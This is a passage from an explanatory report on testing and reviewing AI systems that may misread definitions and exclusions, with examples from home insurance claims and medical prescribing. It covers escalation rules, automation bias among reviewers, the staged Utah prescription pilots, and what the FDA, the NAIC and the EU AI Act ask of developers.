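In this example, review remains worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.3%. If the insurer repairs the fault and wants to drop the review, it would need about 960 independent passes, by the rule of three, to rule out a rate that high. A clean run on 50 new cases would be encouraging but far too small. The formula for when review is worthwhile leaves out the right answers that a reviewer overturns. A hospital also can't easily put a price on a death, so it may prefer to set a maximum acceptable rate for its most serious errors.

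### Repairing the system or narrowing its tasks

When testers know what caused a failure, the obvious choice is to fix it. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), a step-by-step guide for hospitals, recommends adjusting a model's instructions or randomness setting if its answers are inconsistent, and trying a different model if that fails. It also recommends comparing the model's output with clinicians' work and monitoring the system after release.

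If the system makes the same error every time, it will pass the consistency check, and only the comparison with experts can reveal the error. Repairs can introduce new errors, as the stronger instructions did in the spacecraft test, so the insurer has to rerun the whole suite after a repair and include some new cases.

Some developers use automated tests as a gate that a new version must pass before release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared one such gate with two people who judged 60 test cases without knowing its results. The gate had passed 40 cases and failed 20. One person agreed with it on 66.7% of the cases and the other on 63.3%, with kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.167 and zero. Approving all 60 cases would also have produced 66.7% agreement with the gate.

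The paper's explanation is that the gate relied on structural signals, while people judged the content. Both kinds of check can be useful, but a structural check may pass an answer that has the right format and cites a real clause but misapplies an exclusion. A gate for an insurance system therefore needs a separate condition for misreadings, such as no wrongful refusals on held-out cases about exclusions.

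Restricting a system's tasks can be quicker than repairing it. If testing reveals mainly wrongful refusals, the insurer can let the system approve claims but have a handler decide every proposed refusal. The system can then no longer refuse a claim on its own, which is the more harmful error when it is wrong, although wrongful approvals still go through. In medicine, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* similarly lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already issued, but not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

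### Which cases should go to a person?

A common design sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This misses stable errors when the model repeats them with high confidence, as it did with redefined common words. Telling a model to decline when unsure is not a reliable substitute, since the models in the hospital registry study rarely declined.

The table compares four ways of choosing cases for review, using the same 10,000 claims and six wrongful refusals. It assumes that the model's confidence does not help identify these six errors.

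| Cases sent to a person | Number of claims | Wrongful refusals among them | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% with the lowest confidence | 500 | 0.3 on average | £12,500 |
| Fire or vandalism after a long absence | 40 | 6 | £1,000 |
| Every refusal that relies on an exclusion | 900 | 6 | £22,500 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 0.3 on average | £12,500 |

Escalating by case type is by far the cheapest option, but the insurer must already know about the fault and have a reliable way to recognise the affected cases. An ordinary program can do this if the claim form has a box for the date the owner left, but another model may miss some cases if it has to work out from a customer's letter that the owner was away.

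Reviewing every refusal based on an exclusion costs more but can catch faults that nobody has tested for. In this example, it would still prevent more loss than it costs. However, this review happens only if the system's answer mentions an exclusion, and a misreading often leaves one out. To catch a wrongful approval, the insurer needs a separate check of whether an exclusion could apply to the facts of the claim, whatever the answer cites.

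Defined terms need a narrower escalation rule. "Dwelling" matters to almost every claim under the invented clause, so escalating every claim that involves a defined term would send nearly all of them to a person. The insurer could instead have an expert list the definitions that differ from ordinary usage, then escalate only claims where the difference could change the outcome, such as damage to an attached garage.

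A random audit is poor at catching rare errors. A 5% sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of the six wrongful refusals in a year. But it is the only one of the four triggers that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, and it can reveal a problem the other three don't cover. An insurer should use it to check its escalation rules, not as its main protection for customers.

The registry study shows how much a case-type rule can achieve on real records. Matheson and colleagues found that accuracy was below 80% on 18 of 157 questions. The two most complex categories, clinical interpretation and event timing, contained 26 questions, including 12 of those 18. Sending both categories to people would therefore have covered two-thirds of the weak questions while taking only a sixth of all questions away from the models. It would have missed, for example, the question of whether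 the patient had ever had a heart attack, which had an accuracy of 68% despite being in a simple yes/no category. The hospital should also look at the results for individual questions, although these are rough because the study had only 25 patients.

Possible harm is enough to justify some triggers for clinician review, even without a test result. The Utah Department of Commerce says that in another Utah programme for renewing prescriptions, signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy lead to immediate review by a clinician.

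### How well do reviewers catch mistakes?

Escalation helps only if the person who receives the case notices the error, and people often accept a computer's wrong answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

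| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. They were reading images with a simulated product, so the percentages won't carry over directly to claims handlers reading policies, but they suggest that the 60% catch rate in the invented example is optimistic. At 20%, each review of a claim after a long absence would prevent £400 of loss instead of £1,200, which is still far more than the £25 it costs. For less serious errors, a low catch rate could mean that review costs more than it saves.

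*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice. *Black Box Warning* gives a field example in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

Neither of those studies tested a language model's fluent prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong. Confident, well-written text plausibly makes the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this.

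*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found some evidence to the contrary when it looked for signs of copying in a real-world trial. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of those whose patients had not. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians weren't adopting its text directly. But this doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a mistake, because their notes could also look alike if they ignored the chatbot or if it was usually right.

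According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A claims handler could read the claim and the policy, record a decision, and only then see the system's answer. Explanations can make people rely on the system more, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that quotes only the 30-day sentence may therefore do harm, because the handler can't tell that it concerns burst pipes without reading the sentence before.

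An insurer can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by mixing claims with known misreadings into the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers which claims these are, and counting how many they correct. Decisions on these test claims should not reach customers. The test should also include correct readings, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake.

### What review costs

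Careful review can use up much of the time a system was meant to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians used relatively few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

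*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial that found a similarly small effect on diagnosis. Physicians with access to a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for those without it, and scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently gained little from it, even though it did better on these cases than they did, so having a person decide the final answer doesn't guarantee a better one. The insurer should escalate the cases that its handlers judge more accurately than the system does, and it can find these only by testing both on the same claims.

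The time figures come from medicine and don't measure how long it takes to review a coverage decision. Having the handler decide before seeing the system's answer probably takes the most time, because the handler must assess each claim in full. This is more practical for 40 claims a year than for 10,000.

### Reducing review in stages

Two pilots in Utah begin with full review and then relax it. Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm from a misreading, but a treatment on the list can still be wrong for a patient who, for instance, is allergic to it.

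In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. These checks are weekly, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. In *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, Lund (2026) cites the company's announcement that the sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions and that a physician will also review every case with an escalation or a side effect.

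Lund also gives the conditions for moving to the next stage: at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two are weaker evidence than they sound:

- A physician who sees the AI's choice before deciding may defer to it, which would raise the agreement rate. Having the physician choose a treatment first would make the figure more informative.
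- The 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, whether they concern the strength of a cream or a missed allergy.
- In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription, so a lack of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Even then, none in 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. Neither figure shows how many of the cases were hard.

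Acne suits this kind of gradual release because patients can see whether a treatment is working. They check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. The 10% sample would be weak protection by itself. If one misreading affected five prescriptions in a month, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

Doctronic's pilot started in January 2026 and covers drugs for which errors may be harder to notice. It renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A patient who should have stopped taking a blood-pressure drug may feel no different at first. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, and Healthesystems reports that they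 then check 5–10% a month. The company must also send the state a monthly report of the requests and of the system's and physicians' decisions. Sorting disagreements between the system and physicians by drug and reason could show where to keep full review after the early stages end.

The state's agreement with Nolla also affects the company's incentives. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore can't use small print to pass the cost of a misreading to the patient. (The next section covers what regulators require more generally.)

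### Has testing stopped a deployment?

None of these cases shows adversarial tests delaying or stopping a release. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error from a customer, and the Utah restrictions were part of each pilot's design. In the nearest example, Utah's medical licensing board, surprised by the launch of Doctronic's pilot, asked in April for it to stop because of safety risks. The state refused, and the pilot continued (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

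Published cases would be a poor guide to how often testing changes a decision, because a company that finds a serious misreading before launch and drops the product has little reason to announce it, while a customer who is harmed by a misreading after launch may go to a tribunal.

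## What do regulators ask to see?

Regulators mostly ask for evidence of general accuracy. The EU AI Act is binding law, but it requires only an appropriate level of accuracy and testing suited to the system's purpose. A bulletin on AI from US state insurance regulators is guidance, and it leaves the choice of tests to insurers. A discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to describing tests for misreading, but it imposes no duties. None of the three explicitly requires a developer to test for misread definitions or exclusions.

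### The FDA's two axes

FDA (2026) announced its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18 and invited comments on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper concerns only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to its text, it is not even draft guidance. It sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

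Formal FDA policy on generative AI devices could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, but the main guidance followed years later, and in the meantime policy emerged from decisions on individual products. Developers may therefore encounter the new paper's ideas in a product review before any rule exists.

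The paper ranks each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- giving information without directing action, such as a risk score for heart disease
- giving information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
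- acting under a clinician's supervision
- acting with full autonomy

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA approval, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks higher than advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy, which ranks low, though both only provide information. Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke ranks above prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, even if the device does both without a doctor.

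An invented guideline shows how the axes apply to a misreading. Under it, doctors should not give a certain drug to patients with severe kidney disease, defined as a filtration rate (a measure of kidney function) below 30, unless they are on dialysis. One device fails to apply the exclusion and includes the drug in a list of options for a kidney specialist. Another makes the same mistake and instructs a patient to take the drug. The second output is more directive, and the patient is less likely than the specialist to notice the error. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily make the advice less directive.

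A function's position on the grid is meant to help decide how much evidence its maker needs. Neither axis measures how often the device is wrong, so finding its errors still requires testing. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring.

### Competency tests before sale

Testers cannot try every question a user might ask a device, so the FDA is considering a two-stage approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, resembles a board exam, and the second, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice.

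Both stages would test the finished device rather than the language model inside it. This matters for misreading because the contract experiments showed that a model that applies definitions well can still fail when the search component doesn't supply them.

Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. The table pairs five of them with cases that would test the invented guideline.

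| Element | Test case | Misreading it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge, including contraindications | A patient with severe kidney disease who is not on dialysis | The device overlooks the exclusion |
| Quantitative analysis | Two patients, neither on dialysis, with filtration rates of 29 and 30 | The device puts the limit in the wrong place |
| Information gathering | A patient with severe kidney disease whose record doesn't mention dialysis | The device assumes the missing fact |
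| Calibration and deferral | A patient with severe kidney disease who had one dialysis session last month | The device treats "on dialysis" as clear when it isn't |
| Robustness | The same patient described in several ways | The answer depends on the wording |

A company that wrote these cases would catch many of the misreadings described in earlier sections. But it could also satisfy the first element with questions about well-known contraindications, which a model can answer from its training without reading the guideline.

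None of the ten elements specifically covers local definitions, and a shared exam would be a poor way to test them. If one hospital's protocol defined "severe" as a filtration rate below 45, an exam based on the usual limit of 30 could penalise a device for following the protocol. According to WSGR, another law firm, the FDA also contemplates tests that a company develops for its own device. Those tests would suit cases about a particular document's terms.

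The FDA's ideas about marking are stricter. A company would fix its scoring guide and pass mark in advance, and the experts who mark the answers would be independent of both the company and the model's developer. A language model used as a marker would need the same independence. Innolitics welcomes this, and suggests that experts could mark 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and train a model to judge the rest.

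Even independent model judges would tend to miss omissions, so the scoring guide would still need to list the kidney exclusion as a point the answer must include.

### Confirming the results with real patients

Clinical confirmation could take five forms:

- running the device on past patients' records
- "shadow deployment", in which the device processes live cases but nobody sees its answers during care
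- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' assessment of the device's work on real cases
- a prospective clinical study

The FDA does not expect every device to need the last of these. It is also asking how large the samples should be. A sample of real patients, like a random sample of insurance claims, may include few or no cases where a rare exclusion applies, so somebody still has to write those cases for the benchmark.

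Comparing a device's overall accuracy with that of clinicians could also hide a misreading. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that performance might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Suppose that an exclusion matters for 2% of patients. A device is right for 99% of ordinary patients and 60% of those affected by the exclusion, while the median clinician is right for 95% and 90%. The device is right more often overall, by 98.2% to 94.9%, but makes four times as many errors on the patients the exclusion protects. Comparing results for each type of case would reveal this.

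*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a more basic gap. A company should derive its pass marks from the requirements it set when designing the device, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Writing them is hard for open-ended conversation but easier where a written rule decides the answer, because the tester can take the requirement from the rule.

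### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmark on a schedule and after changes, independent clinicians could review samples of real answers, and software could detect declining performance. The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, much as the Utah pilots release a system in stages.

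Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange because a study before sale examines one version of a device with one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change and can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm also says that the cost of evidence before sale can bankrupt a company. Lenz is more sceptical that the exchange will happen, since the FDA has suggested similar ones for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

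Monitoring is a weak substitute for testing for misread exclusions before sale. If a device has failed to apply the kidney exclusion since its first day, a search for declining performance won't find the fault. Repeating the original benchmark won't find it either if no case covered the exclusion. If the exclusion matters for one patient in 500, a review of 200 random answers has only about a one-in-three chance of including such a patient. Testers can write these cases from the guideline before sale, so there is little reason to wait for the fault to show up in a real patient's case.

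Monitoring is much better suited to detecting change. A company that builds a device on another firm's model may not know when that firm changes the model, and the FDA is asking how companies should detect such changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough. A nightly run would catch a new misreading of the exclusion if the test included both a patient on dialysis and one who was not.

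The FDA has also proposed letting model developers voluntarily give it confidential files describing a model's known limitations, the ways it fails and how updates will be announced. Hall Render notes that submitting such a file would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use. The maker of a device that used the model would still have to show that the finished product was safe and effective.

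### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. One dispute is over the idea of competency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for testing defined tasks instead, such as identifying suitable treatments or recognising when to involve a clinician. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, thinks "competency" implies a general, human-like ability that the tests can't establish.

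The Chamber's approach would probably expose misreadings better. The Chamber wants an evaluation to identify where a system is reliable and where it isn't, whereas a single competency score could hide a failure on exclusions. But its example tasks are broad, and a test of "identifying appropriate treatment options" would catch the kidney error only if the cases included kidney patients.

The Chamber also opposes treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. It would look at what happens between the answer and any treatment, including whether a qualified person checks the answer. The FDA is concerned that patients may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. The two positions differ on where the burden of proof should lie, but they are compatible for the invented guideline, because a patient who reads about the drug before an appointment faces less danger than one instructed by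 the device to take it tonight.

The Chamber also objects that the grid lacks clear criteria for placing a device, so two companies could classify similar products differently. It fears that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to fall outside a category instead of reducing the risk.

Another dispute is over who is responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Their argument is persuasive for faults in the product itself, but a maker can't test how its device reads a hospital's own protocol unless the hospital provides it.

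Some lawyers also question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Insurance supervision in the United States

In December 2023, the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin becomes guidance in a state only when that state's insurance department issues it. It explains how the department expects insurers to comply with existing laws.

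The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, including claims decisions. A department investigating an insurer can ask for its records of validation, testing and auditing. The bulletin doesn't specify which kinds of case to test or what failure rate is acceptable, so an insurer could present a high average score on typical claims and have no evidence of how its model handles the 30-day sentence in the invented clause.

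An examiner could still find the fault by asking for results on claims refused under an exclusion, or by supplying two claims that differ only in the cause of damage, such as a fire and a burst pipe after the same long absence. The bulletin allows such enquiries but doesn't require them.

The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that state regulators began piloting in 2026. The questions cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks, which of its systems are high-risk and what data they use. The answers can help an examiner decide what to investigate, but they won't reveal a misreading that the insurer has never tested for.

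### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) places its main testing duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices that need outside assessment before sale, systems that help courts interpret and apply the law, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act does not list systems that decide home insurance claims, so the insurer in the invented example would probably fall outside these duties.

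Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The developer's instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. Robustness here includes coping with errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A system could misread an exclusion the same way every time and still be consistent and accurate on average, so checking it against Article 15 alone might not reveal the error.

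Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. If a developer knows that a medical device must apply contraindications, misreading one is a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out of the tests would be hard to defend. However, the Act largely lets the developer choose the cases and thresholds.

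As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers therefore need to check the current consolidated version of the Act for the start date.
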